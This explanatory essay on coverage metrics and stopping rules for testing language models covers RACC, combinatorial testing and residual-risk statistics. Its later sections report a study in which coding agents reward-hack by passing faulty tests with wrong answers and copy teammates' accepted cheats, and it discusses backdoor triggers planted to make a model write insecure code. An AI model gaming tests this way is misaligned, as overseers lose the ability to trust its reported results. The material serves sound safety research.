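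Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to detect attacks from the number of active neurons in each part of the model. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models, and it did fairly well on kinds of attack missing from its training data, so it could be a useful filter for incoming prompts. However, it was trained on 5,000 labelled examples, and on Pythia-12B it misclassified about 18% of one set of ordinary questions as attacks. It also classifies one prompt at a time, so it can't show whether a test suite has missed anything.

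In a small experiment on Llama-2, coverage also helped to find successful attacks. By the fifth round, the coverage-guided search had found 32, compared with 12 for a random search. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results when a failure was an untrue or toxic answer rather than a successful attack. Its nine criteria covered attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty about its next token. On Llama-2 7B, an average of 76% of the guided tests triggered a failure, compared with 57% for the baseline methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%.

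### A measure built around safety

Wei and colleagues designed RACC to remove activity unrelated to safety. It computes six coverage criteria from 64 safety directions per layer.

Three of the criteria treat each direction separately. They count the directions on which some prompt scores above a threshold, the directions that rank among a prompt's two strongest, and the ranges of intensity that the suite reaches. The other three measure combinations, such as which pairs of directions are active together or which groups of similar prompts the suite has reached.

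Wei and colleagues wanted the measure to barely change when testers add paraphrases or harmless prompts, and to rise when they add successful attacks. They tested it on three models with about 7 billion parameters, using harmful prompts from the benchmarks SorryBench, which has 44 categories of harm, and ORBench-Toxic, which has ten. The table gives the average relative change in coverage after they added the same number of prompts of each kind. The neuron columns average five older criteria, and the RACC columns average RACC's six.

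| Prompts added | SorryBench: neurons | SorryBench: RACC | ORBench: neurons | ORBench: RACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More ordinary harmful prompts | 8.75% | 5.82% | 7.90% | 11.02% |
| Paraphrases | 7.77% | 1.74% | 21.65% | 6.74% |
| Harmless prompts | 21.56% | 0.76% | 43.26% | 2.68% |
| Successful attacks | 9.60% | 7.67% | 12.89% | 17.89% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron average more than anything else. A team rewarded for raising this average could therefore improve its score fastest by adding everyday questions to a safety test. The increase came mainly from criteria that count the most active neurons, patterns among those neurons, or clusters of activations. Classic neuron coverage was already at 99% on SorryBench and rose by only 0.56%.

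RACC barely changed when harmless prompts were added, which is an improvement. It also ranked prompts well in a test where half of a pool of SorryBench prompts consisted of paraphrases and harmless instructions. About 50% of the prompts in a random half of the pool would be useful, compared with 70% in the half selected by RACC's ranking and 25% in the half selected by the neuron ranking. For suites of 100 prompts, going from two categories of harm to ten raised RACC by 52% and the neuron average by 1%.

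The evidence that RACC responds specifically to successful attacks is weaker. On SorryBench, the criterion that counts directions above a threshold rose by 5.18% when the researchers added ordinary harmful prompts and by 5.01% when they added successful attacks.

The paper's sensitivity tests on Vicuna are even less favourable. Wei and colleagues tried three fixed settings for each of the six criteria on both benchmarks, 36 cases in all. Their tables show attacks raising the individual criteria more than ordinary harmful prompts did in only four of these cases, although they write that this happened consistently. A likely reason is that RACC scores the activations a prompt produces, not the model's reply, so a prompt about weapons can score highly whether the model refuses or complies.

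Because RACC's directions come from known hazards, suites about new hazards score lower. Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm and tested it on suites of 100 prompts. Coverage was 10% lower than for a fully matching suite when one of the suite's two categories was new, and 25% lower when both were. A tester who used RACC to compare suites would therefore tend to rank those about unfamiliar hazards last, although they might be the most informative to run.

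### Ranking, detecting and predicting

The positive results in these studies are for ranking test suites, detecting unusual inputs, or finding more failures with a fixed number of tests. A stopping rule instead requires predicting how many failures remain undiscovered.

RACC can rank test suites by whether they cover more known categories of harm with fewer irrelevant prompts. Most of the criteria that Ren and colleagues tested can rank suites by how varied they are. But even the best of ten suites may miss most of a model's failures.

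The attack classifier works because jailbreaks tend to produce different activations from everyday questions. If the invoice agent pays the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, the prompt may look ordinary, and a detector for unusual inputs would have no basis for flagging it.

Even if coverage correctly ranks test suites by how many failures they find, it may not indicate how many remain. Suppose suite A has 60% coverage and finds 30 failures, while suite B has 80% and finds 40. Suite B leaves 10 failures undiscovered if the model has 50 in total, but 4,960 if it has 5,000. To justify stopping at 80% coverage, we would need evidence that suites with that coverage usually leave few failures undiscovered.

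### The missing experiment

Researchers could test a stopping rule directly:

1. Before testing, they choose the coverage units, the threshold and the stopping level, for example 80%.
2. They add tests until coverage reaches that level, record the failures they have found, and stop.
3. They run a large new sample of inputs like those the model will receive in use, search separately for rare failures, and count the failures that the original tests missed.
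4. They repeat the procedure with other stopping levels, models and sources of tests.

Researchers would also need a control group of test campaigns that run the same number of tests but ignore coverage. If those campaigns left equally few failures undetected, the number of tests would explain the stopping rule's success. There is a similar dispute in ordinary software testing about whether coverage matters once test suite size is accounted for.

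The rule would gain support if campaigns that stopped at 80% coverage consistently left few failures, and fewer than the control campaigns did. Wide variation in the number left would count against it. For example, if two campaigns both stopped at 80%, and 100,000 new inputs then revealed 10 new failures in one model and 1,000 in the other, testers could infer little about the remaining risk from reaching 80%.

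The experiment would need a very large follow-up sample, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs will probably not appear in a sample of 10,000. Somebody would also have to judge all the outputs. A version that takes less work could train known faults into a model, much as mutation testing plants errors in code. Researchers would then know how many faults there were to find, although planted faults might be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

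None of the four language-model studies described here ran this experiment. In their main comparisons and searches, the researchers fixed the number of tests and observed the resulting coverage or failures, whereas a stopping rule fixes the coverage level and lets the number of tests vary. Ren and colleagues say they chose their sample sizes of 1,000 and 5,000 empirically, and they leave how large a test suite should be to future work.

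## Failures that arise from familiar features in combination or context

A test suite can exercise every unit in a model and still miss many failures, because a failure may depend on which units are active together. Suppose a model misbehaves only when features i and j are both active. One test has activated i and another has activated j. Both outputs were fine, and a coverage tool counts both features as covered. Premise 2 fails here because the undiscovered behaviour involves only units that have already been exercised. The tests that exercised i and j also showed nothing wrong, which is a problem for premise 3.

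The failure may occur only when more than two features combine, when feature i comes before feature j, or when j is unusually strong. It may also require a particular context, such as a conversation in which the user has already waived a safety check.

### Full coverage and a missed failure

In this invented example, the invoice agent should confirm any new bank account with the supplier before paying into it, but it skips this step when the payment is urgent. The dictionary has three relevant features, and testers run the first four tests.

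| Test | Request | Payment | Urgency | New account | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay a regular supplier by noon | active | active | – | Pays correctly |
| 2 | Pay next month's invoice into a new account | active | – | active | Asks for confirmation |
| 3 | Update a supplier's account details at once | – | active | active | Asks for confirmation |
| 4 | Give the office opening hours | – | – | – | Answers correctly |
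| 5 (not run) | Pay an invoice into a new account by noon | active | active | active | Pays without asking |

Feature coverage reaches 3 out of 3 after two tests. For any two features, the four tests also cover every combination, with both active, neither active, and each active without the other. The failure occurs only when all three features are active together, which no test includes, so the agent passes all four tests and later pays a fraudster.

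If a programmer had written this fault as "if payment and urgent and new account", engineers would probably have caught it, because MC/DC requires a test in which all three conditions are true, as in test 5. MC/DC needs only four tests for this decision, and it stays practical across a program because most decisions in code have few conditions and engineers can read them. A language model has no written conditions like these for engineers to read. The US standards agency NIST considers neural networks difficult, if not impossible, to verify with MC/DC, because their behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of input rather than on written decisions.

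### How many combinations there are

Testers could make combinations the coverage units. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Units | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 64 safety directions | 2,016 | 41,664 |
| 16,384 features | 134 million | 730 billion |
| 1,048,576 features | 550 billion | 190 quadrillion |

If order matters, the 134 million pairs become 268 million. If strength matters instead, and testers divide each feature's values into four bands, every pair has 16 versions, which makes about 2.1 billion in total.

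Covering these pairs could take far fewer tests than there are pairs, because one test can cover many of them. Suppose the 16,384 features were switches that testers could set as they liked. They could number the switches from 0 to 16,383 in 14-digit binary. For each digit, they would run one test with a switch on only if its number has a 1 in that position, and another with every switch reversed. Any two switches differ in at least one digit, so these 28 tests cover both cases in which one is on and the other is off. Two more tests, one with every switch on and one with every switch off, cover the remaining cases. Thirty tests would therefore cover all 134 million pairs.

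Twenty-eight of those tests, though, need 8,192 features active at once, while a dictionary may allow only 64 per token. With prompts, testers can only write text and see which features respond, and some pairs may never occur together in any text that makes sense. Researchers can instead force features on by editing the activations, but a failure produced this way might never happen with a real prompt.

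Combinations of rare features are the hardest to encounter in testing. If two features are each active on one token in 10,000, independently of each other, they coincide on one token in 100 million, which is the length of the entire suite of 100,000 conversations in the earlier cost example. Three such features would coincide on one token in a trillion.

Testers could use a looser rule and count a pair as covered whenever both features occur anywhere in the same conversation. A conversation that activates 4,000 different features would then cover about 8 million pairs. Most of these pairs would be accidental, such as a greeting in the first line and a tax rate in the last, and covering them would provide little evidence that the model handles the paired features well together.

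### A pairwise criterion in practice

RACC, the coverage method built on safety directions, includes a criterion for pairs:

pairwise coverage = pairs (i, j) with f_i(x) > ε and f_j(x) > ε on the same test x ÷ 2,016

Here f_i(x) is the score of prompt x on direction i, and Wei and colleagues set the threshold ε at 2.5. The harmless-looking question about protecting user data from hackers exceeded the threshold on 24 directions, so this single prompt covered 276 pairs, nearly 14% of the total.

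On Qwen, one of the three main models tested, the ordinary suite of harmful prompts already scored 1.00 on both benchmarks. Adding successful attacks raised the score by 0.01% on one and 0.00% on the other. A team using this criterion would stop testing Qwen before trying any attacks.

The threshold is probably too low for Qwen, and a higher one would leave some room for coverage to rise. But measured coverage would then depend largely on the threshold chosen. On Vicuna, an ordinary suite covered 77% of pairs with the threshold ε at 1.5, 32% at 2.5 and 15% at 4.

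Another RACC criterion groups the calibration prompts into 32 clusters by their patterns of scores and counts how many clusters a suite reaches. On Qwen, ordinary suites reached 73% and 66% of the clusters on the two benchmarks, and adding attacks raised coverage by a relative 12% and 51%. This coarser measure can still guide testing where the pairwise one can't. But because it assigns every prompt to the nearest cluster, it can't represent a combination unlike any in the 100 calibration prompts.

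The pairwise criterion also counts only pairs in which both directions are active. Some failures occur because one feature is active and another is not, as with the agent whose feature for "ask before acting" stays inactive whenever money is involved. Pairwise software testing normally includes these cases. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) gives an example of four tests of four yes-or-no factors that include both values of every factor but only 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values.

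### The few-factor rule

Combinatorial testing, also called t-way testing, keeps the number of combinations manageable. Testers choose a small number t and build a suite that includes every combination of values for any t factors. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) starts with a program that must run on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. The program has eight possible configurations, but testing four is enough to cover all pairs. (These four tests have the same structure as the first four tests of the invoice agent.) The reduction grows quickly with size. A machine with 20 controls, each with 10 settings, has 10^20 configurations, but 180 tests can cover all pairs. For ten on-off factors, 13 tests cover all triples, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

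The method relies on each failure having few causes, and good evidence from ordinary software supports this. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls reported in enough detail, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures. No failure they reviewed needed more than six conditions.

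The exceptions can still be serious. One medical device failed only when it had administered a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A test suite that covers only pairs of conditions would probably miss this four-way combination.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the interaction rule. It describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that nothing guarantees finding every defect. If the rule applied to features, a model tester would have a principled reason to stop after covering all combinations of up to six features. This would still be impossible for a large dictionary, but it might be feasible for a short list of directions.

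One reason to doubt that the rule applies to language models is that its best explanation is specific to code. Kuhn (2016) counted the conditions in 7,685 "if" and "while" expressions from avionics software, and the distribution resembled that of the number of factors involved in faults in untested programs. Kacker and Kuhn (2016), in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, used the distribution of branch conditions in a model that closely reproduced the fault data. On this explanation, failures involve few factors because programmers write expressions with few conditions. In a language model, each neuron adds up contributions from many others, so a failure could result from fifty features that each shift the output slightly in the wrong direction.

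The 2004 study also limited its conclusion to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose variables have a small set of discrete values. Conversations are sequences of events, and the strength of a feature can vary continuously. For continuous variables, Kuhn and colleagues recommend dividing the values into classes that the software should treat alike, but nobody knows where to draw the boundaries between classes for a feature.

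A factor in the software studies also does not necessarily correspond to one feature in a dictionary. In those studies, a factor is something a person would name, like the battery being charged. "The user is in a hurry" is one factor to a tester, but it might activate a dozen features in one dictionary and three in another. A failure that a tester attributes to two factors could therefore involve many more features.

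Some failures of neural networks seem simple when described in human terms. Kuhn cites a car whose camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, which he counts as two factors, but he leaves open whether the rule holds for autonomous systems in general. Researchers have applied combinatorial testing to neural networks by pairing real-world disturbances or, as in *CIT4DNN*, by combining values in the internal coordinates of a model that generates test images. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that such methods aim for diversity and coverage and don't predict how an interaction will affect behaviour.

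### Four hundred combinations per question

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured what tests of single changes miss. They varied the inputs to models that answer questions about images, and didn't examine the models' internal features. They altered each image in five ways, such as blur or noise, and each question in five ways, such as typing errors, with each alteration at four strengths. This gave 20 changes to the image alone, 20 to the question alone and 400 combinations of the two, which they ran for 1,500 questions on four small models.

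They then selected the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and under all 40 single changes. The two Qwen models failed 29% and 26% of these questions under at least one combination of changes. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when either the image was slightly blurred or the question was slightly garbled, but answered "Brown" when both were. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combinations caused a failure, so an average score would have looked excellent.

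Most of the failures were real. About 90% recurred when rerun, while fewer than 1% of matched passing cases became failures. The paper's own review of 71 recorded failures classified 80% as valid combined failures, after disputes about wording and format were resolved.

Testing only at maximum strength would miss some failures. Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed at some other strength. This is partly because the stronger version of a typing error is a different error in a different place, and does not include the weaker one.

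Because they had run the whole set, Wan and Wang could check how well shorter suites would have done. This table gives the share of vulnerable questions that 25 combined tests per question would have found:

| How the 25 tests are chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover all pairs of factors | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| By what had failed on other models | 80% | 80% |

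The four factors in the pairwise suites were the type and strength of the image change and the type and strength of the text change. The suites reached 100% pairwise coverage but missed more than 40% of the vulnerable questions, because many failures occurred only with a particular combination of all four factors. Covering pairs was better than choosing tests at random, but knowing where other models had failed was much more useful than spreading tests evenly over the combinations.

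The models were small and the changes to inputs were mechanical, so the percentages may not carry over to an agent handling invoices. But the results show that a model can pass tests of each ingredient separately and still be vulnerable on a substantial share of requests, even with only two ingredients.

### A teammate's accepted cheat

Testers can combine only the factors they have listed. For agents that work in teams, an important factor is what the other agents have done.

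In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to bypass tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

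Working alone, 7% of agents based on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's code, labelled as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | None | One | Three |
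|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row probably comes from a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they read that sentence and had no cheat to copy, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated with an empty file and without the sentence. The sentence accurately describes how the system works, and few testers would think to vary it.

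Other small changes in context had large effects. Vaid found that copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file included the fact that an audit had later overturned the acceptance. Agents copied a cheat in 48 of 84 cases when another agent had written it, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had.

Earlier events in a conversation also affected how often agents cheated. After seeing a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat accepted. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The new task was the same in each case, so a suite that starts every test in a fresh conversation would miss most of this effect.

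In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on one problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, so a short test would have underestimated how far it spread. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread also depended on the task.

Chen and colleagues, who built the SafeAudit tool, describe a similar dependence on earlier steps when agents use tools. An agent may look up an account number correctly and transfer the money correctly, but cause harm because the number went out of date between the two steps. They also note that ambiguous tool settings or conflicting instructions can be enough to make an agent act unsafely instead of asking for verification.

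Vaid's agents saw code, test results and words like "accepted", all of which occur in ordinary programming tests. Testing agents alone on programming tasks could plausibly activate the features for all of these and still reveal almost no cheating. But Vaid didn't measure feature coverage, so we don't know whether seeing a teammate's cheat accepted also activates features that solo tasks don't.

A tester who had listed "a teammate's cheat is visible" as a factor would have found the problem with very few tests. The hard part was thinking of the factor, and testers would have no reason to look for it if their coverage report showed no gaps. The need to test this factor also varies by model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

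Testing is another context. If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated, covering a unit shows only how the model behaves when that unit is active during a test.

### When the danger has its own feature

Defenders of coverage can reply that the model must somehow represent any combination it treats differently. A network with many layers might combine "payment", "urgency" and "new account" into a single feature in a later layer, for urgent payments to new accounts. None of the company's four tests would activate it. Measuring coverage of that layer would show the feature as untested, and a tester who read its description could write test 5.

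Vaid provides related evidence that context left a measurable trace in the activations of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. He trained a probe, a simple detector that reads activations, to recognise statements that cheating on the tests was permitted. On a scale where 0 is an agent working alone and 1 is an agent told that it may cheat, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49. Those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

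That trace might not appear as a coverage gap. Suppose "cheating is permitted" were a coverage unit with a threshold of 0.4. A single test that gives the agent permission would push the score to about 1 and cover the unit, even if the testers never showed the agent a teammate's cheat. With a threshold of 0.6, an accepted cheat would not count as exercising the unit. Vaid also knew what to look for when he trained the probe, whereas coverage is supposed to help testers who don't.

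The dictionary partly determines whether a combination gets its own feature. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a body of text, and if urgent payments to new accounts are rare in that text, it may represent them using the three familiar features. A wider dictionary might give the combination its own feature, but it would also add many more rare features to explain.

The model may also fail because it doesn't treat the combination differently. In the invoice example, the agent might handle test 5 like any other urgent payment and skip the additional confirmation step that the correct response requires. Test 5 would then add no coverage, because the model does what it did in test 1.

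A list of unexercised features could reveal some hidden triggers but miss others. Suppose somebody trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular nonsense phrase. If that phrase has its own feature, ordinary tests will leave the feature inactive, and it will appear on the list. Suppose instead that the trigger is a request for code in a prompt that mentions the year 2027. Features for code and for dates are common, and testers will have exercised both many times. The list would then help only if training had also created a separate feature for the insecure behaviour and the dictionary had captured it.

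An audit of models with planted objectives could measure how often this reply is right. One team would train several models to pursue a hidden objective, each with a different trigger. A second team, unaware of the objectives, would run ordinary test suites and list the features that stayed inactive. The first team would then check whether any of those features corresponded to the planted behaviour, and count how many harmless features the second team would have had to examine before reaching it. Finding the objective by searching the features for suspicious topics would not be enough, because that can succeed even if ordinary tests had already activated the relevant feature.

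Success in such an audit would still leave some doubt about natural failures, because training a model towards a deliberate objective may create a more distinct feature than an ordinary mistake does. Coverage is most likely to reveal behaviour that the model produces through a separate mechanism that ordinary tests don't activate. It is unlikely to reveal failures in which the model relies on its usual mechanism when it should have stopped, as when the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier.

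## Stopping when new tests stop adding coverage

Saturation looks more promising than the share of units exercised, which can't provide the link to residual risk that premise 4 needs. If thousands of realistic prompts in a row activate no new features, then new features must be rare in realistic prompts. If every undiscovered failure activated a new feature, those failures would be rare too. We can use statistics to make this argument exact without knowing the total number of units, which for features depends on the dictionary.

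### Units seen only once

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows its method from ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but can estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to a species not yet caught. *STADS* treats each test input as an insect and the coverage units it exercises as its species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test exercises a unit that no earlier test exercised.

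Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate of it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War:

discovery probability ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of units that exactly one test has exercised. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates the estimate on simulated naval messages, each with a three-letter key. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had occurred exactly once, so the estimate was 802/2,000, or 0.401. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% had a key that had not appeared in the first 2,000 messages.

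To see why this works, suppose each test exercises a unit with probability p. The next test can discover that unit only if all n tests so far have missed it, so on average the unit adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the discovery probability. The chance that exactly one of the n tests has exercised it is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same when p is small. Summing over all units gives the estimate, without needing to know p for any of them.

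Böhme also shows why testers shouldn't judge saturation by the time since the last discovery. He ran an automatic test generator on an image library. The last new path through the program was 18 minutes old after 12 hours but only 31 seconds old after 24 hours, even though discovery had slowed down. The number of paths seen only once had dropped from 447 in 63.6 million tests to 95 in 124.8 million, so the estimated discovery rate had fallen from 7 to 0.8 per million tests.

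### From new units to new failures

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the argument as a chain:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ expected number of new units per test

For the next test X, the three quantities are:

- residual risk = P(X triggers a failure not yet seen)
- discovery probability = P(X exercises at least one unit not yet seen)
- expected new units = Σ k × P(X exercises exactly k units not yet seen)

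The left-hand inequality holds because Lee and Böhme count every kind of failure as a separate unit. If testing has produced no failures, any input that fails must reach a new unit. The right-hand inequality holds because a test that reaches 1,000 new units still counts as only one test that reaches new units.

When one test can exercise many units, Turing and Good's formula estimates the last quantity in the chain, which can be far too high. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program that has a rarely used branch about 1,000 units long. Their correction replaces the number of units seen once with the number of tests that contain such a unit:

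| Runs | Units seen once | Runs containing such a unit | Good-Turing estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

Run 100 is the first to enter the long branch. The Good-Turing estimate jumps to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1, while the corrected estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03. The statisticians Ma and Chao developed the correction with Chinese poetry in mind, where several rare characters can appear in the same line. Testers can update the corrected estimate as they test, without storing which units every test exercised.

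Lee and Böhme ran random tests on eight real programs for 24 hours, 20 times each, then kept testing to measure how often the tests actually reached new code. The median error of the corrected estimate was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. It ranged from a fiftieth of Good-Turing's error on the database SQLite to almost the same error on the image library libpng. Under a rule to stop once the discovery probability fell below 1 in 1,000, testing of SQLite should have ended after 6.4 minutes. The corrected estimate would have ended it after 7.2 minutes, and Good-Turing after almost six hours.

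In four programs with bugs that random testing could find, the corrected estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times the measured residual risk. It erred on the safe side, as expected, because most newly covered code contains no bug. But the bugs in this experiment were crashes, which a tool detects automatically.

### The same calculation for a language model

Suppose the developers of the invoice agent draw 10,000 conversations at random from a pilot, judge every one, and find no failures. Suppose also that 600 features were each active in exactly one conversation, and that 240 of the conversations had at least one of these features active.

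- Good-Turing: 600 ÷ 10,000 = 0.06
- Corrected: 240 ÷ 10,000 = 0.024

About one new conversation in 42 would therefore activate a feature that no test had activated. By the chain, the residual risk should be at most 2.4%. The model can behave randomly and still meet Böhme's requirement that the same input always exercises the same units, because he allows testers to treat chance events inside the program as part of the input.

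Suppose the developers count the 64 safety directions instead. If many conversations have exercised each direction, none was seen only once, and the estimate is zero, even though the model, tests and answers are the same as before. Coarser units make testing appear finished sooner. With a single unit, "the model replied", the estimate would reach zero after two tests.

The chain still holds here, because a failure that nobody has seen counts as an undiscovered unit, so the true discovery probability includes it. But testers don't know the true value, and they estimate it only from units that have already appeared. Böhme points out that until a failure occurs, the number of units seen once is the same whether or not failures count as units. He uses this to extend the estimate from paths to failures. It also means that, until a failure occurs, the estimate is the same for a model that never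 fails and for one that fails in 1 conversation in 5,000 while using only familiar features.

This is consistent with the derivation above, which is about averages over many test campaigns. A failure with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would appear exactly once in about 27% of campaigns with 10,000 tests, which would raise the average. In about another 14% of campaigns, it would not appear at all. Developers who have seen no failure may have run one of these, in which case the failure adds nothing to their estimate.

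Böhme's framework assumes that the rare species already found carry almost all the information about species still missing. This is plausible for program paths, and his experiments support it. For the assumption to hold for language model failures, they would have to turn up in much the same way as rare features do, which nobody has shown.

### What failure-free tests show without coverage

There is a simpler bound. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

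(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Independent tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 1 |

The 3/n bound doesn't require measuring coverage. For the invoice agent it is 0.03%, 80 times lower than the 2.4% from the feature count. The corrected estimate can fall below 3/n only when fewer than three tests contain a unit seen once, and then it is no longer a 95% bound. So testers who have judged every output can't get a tighter defensible bound from the coverage estimate.

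The two papers are consistent with this. When no unit has been seen exactly once, Lee and Böhme set the count to 1 instead of 0, so their estimate never falls below 1/n. That is a sensible guess, but a model with a failure rate of 1/n would still pass all n tests 37% of the time. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is below 1/n. With 10,000 tests, this guarantees a typical error of less than 0.01, which doesn't help much when the rate we care about is 0.0003. The actual error may be much smaller.

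The bound also depends on the judge. If the people or models reading the outputs notice only half of the failures, 3/n becomes 6/n.

Coverage has a clearer role when running the model is cheap and judging its answers is expensive. The residual risk splits into two parts:

residual risk = P(failure with a new unit) + P(failure with familiar units only)

The discovery probability bounds the first part, and testers can estimate it from millions of unread conversations. Bounding the second part still requires judged tests. If testers use 10 million unread conversations to bound the first part at 2 in 100,000, and 10,000 judged ones to bound the second at 30 in 100,000, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about familiar features, and more coverage would not reduce it.

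Walkinshaw and colleagues use learning theory to calculate, before any test has run, how many random tests will guarantee saturation with a chosen probability. They checked the result on 7,198 units of Java code and a simulated driver. This could spare testers from guessing when coverage has levelled off. Coverage may take a long time to level off, and they mention an experiment in which a week of automatic testing was not enough. But the guarantee is only about coverage, so it does not reduce the second part of the risk.

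### When the tests differ from use

Both the coverage estimate and the 3/n bound assume that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Böhme says his estimates hold only for inputs the test generator can produce, and only while it keeps producing them in the same proportions.

The independence assumption is easy to violate. Suppose testers write 10,000 prompts from 100 templates, and all the prompts from one template pass or fail together. They then have only 100 independent tests, so the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%.

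The mix of requests also changes over time. If requests about customs duties make up 1 in 10,000 pilot conversations and the invoice agent gets every one of them wrong, it still has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If the company then starts importing goods and 1 request in 50 is about customs duties, the failure rate rises to 2%, more than 60 times the bound, even though the model hasn't changed.

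Adversaries are a worse problem, because they look for inputs that make the model fail. If ordinary users would type a certain phrase once in ten billion requests, no realistic number of random tests will include it. But someone who discovers that the phrase causes a failure can send it a thousand times in an afternoon and tell others, so the risk has little to do with how often the phrase occurs in ordinary use.

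### Tests that follow coverage

Testers break the assumption when they use coverage to choose the next test, as Ren and colleagues did in their guided search. Greybox fuzzers, which test ordinary software, do this routinely. They keep any input that reached new code and alter it to make new tests, so the chance of reaching a given unit changes during the campaign.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided testing substantially underestimate the residual risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who relies on them may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

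Lee and Böhme compared two ways of dealing with this on their eight programs. The "reset" estimator counts only the tests since the tool last kept a new input. Its results were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program. The "mean local" estimator makes a separate estimate for each kept input and weights it by how often the tool chooses that input to alter. Its results were too high by a factor of about 70 on average, or about 33 after correcting for units that appear together. Part of the excess comes from newly kept inputs. The tool has hardly altered them yet, so the formula gives them a high chance of leading to something new.

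An estimate that is 33 times too high is safe to use, but it makes testing run longer than necessary. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the next input the tool generates, not to the next request from a user.

Another proposal is to wait until the number of units seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Its proponents think that guidance from coverage hardly affects the statistics by then, so testers can estimate how much code is reachable and continue until they have reached it. Testing is not necessarily complete when the two counts are equal. With 1,000 equally likely units and one unit per test, the counts become equal after about 2,000 tests, when roughly 135 units are still unseen and the discovery probability is about 13.5%.

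*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, describes a planned test of this proposal. The paper is a registered report for a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference, written before the experiment was run, so it contains no results. The researchers plan to run guided and unguided campaigns on the same real programs and check whether the two estimates of reachable code agree at the balance point. They also plan to generate ten artificial programs whose reachable code is known in advance.

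### Very low failure rates

Needing 3 billion tests, as in the last row of the table above, is an old problem in safety-critical software. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone cannot show that such systems fail as rarely as they need to, and Butler and Finelli argued the same in a separate paper. A typical target for the most critical aircraft functions is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

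Littlewood and Strigini also made a Bayesian version of the argument. Suppose testers consider every failure rate equally likely before testing, and n tests then pass. The probability that the next n uses also pass is (n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the invoice agent has about an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without one.

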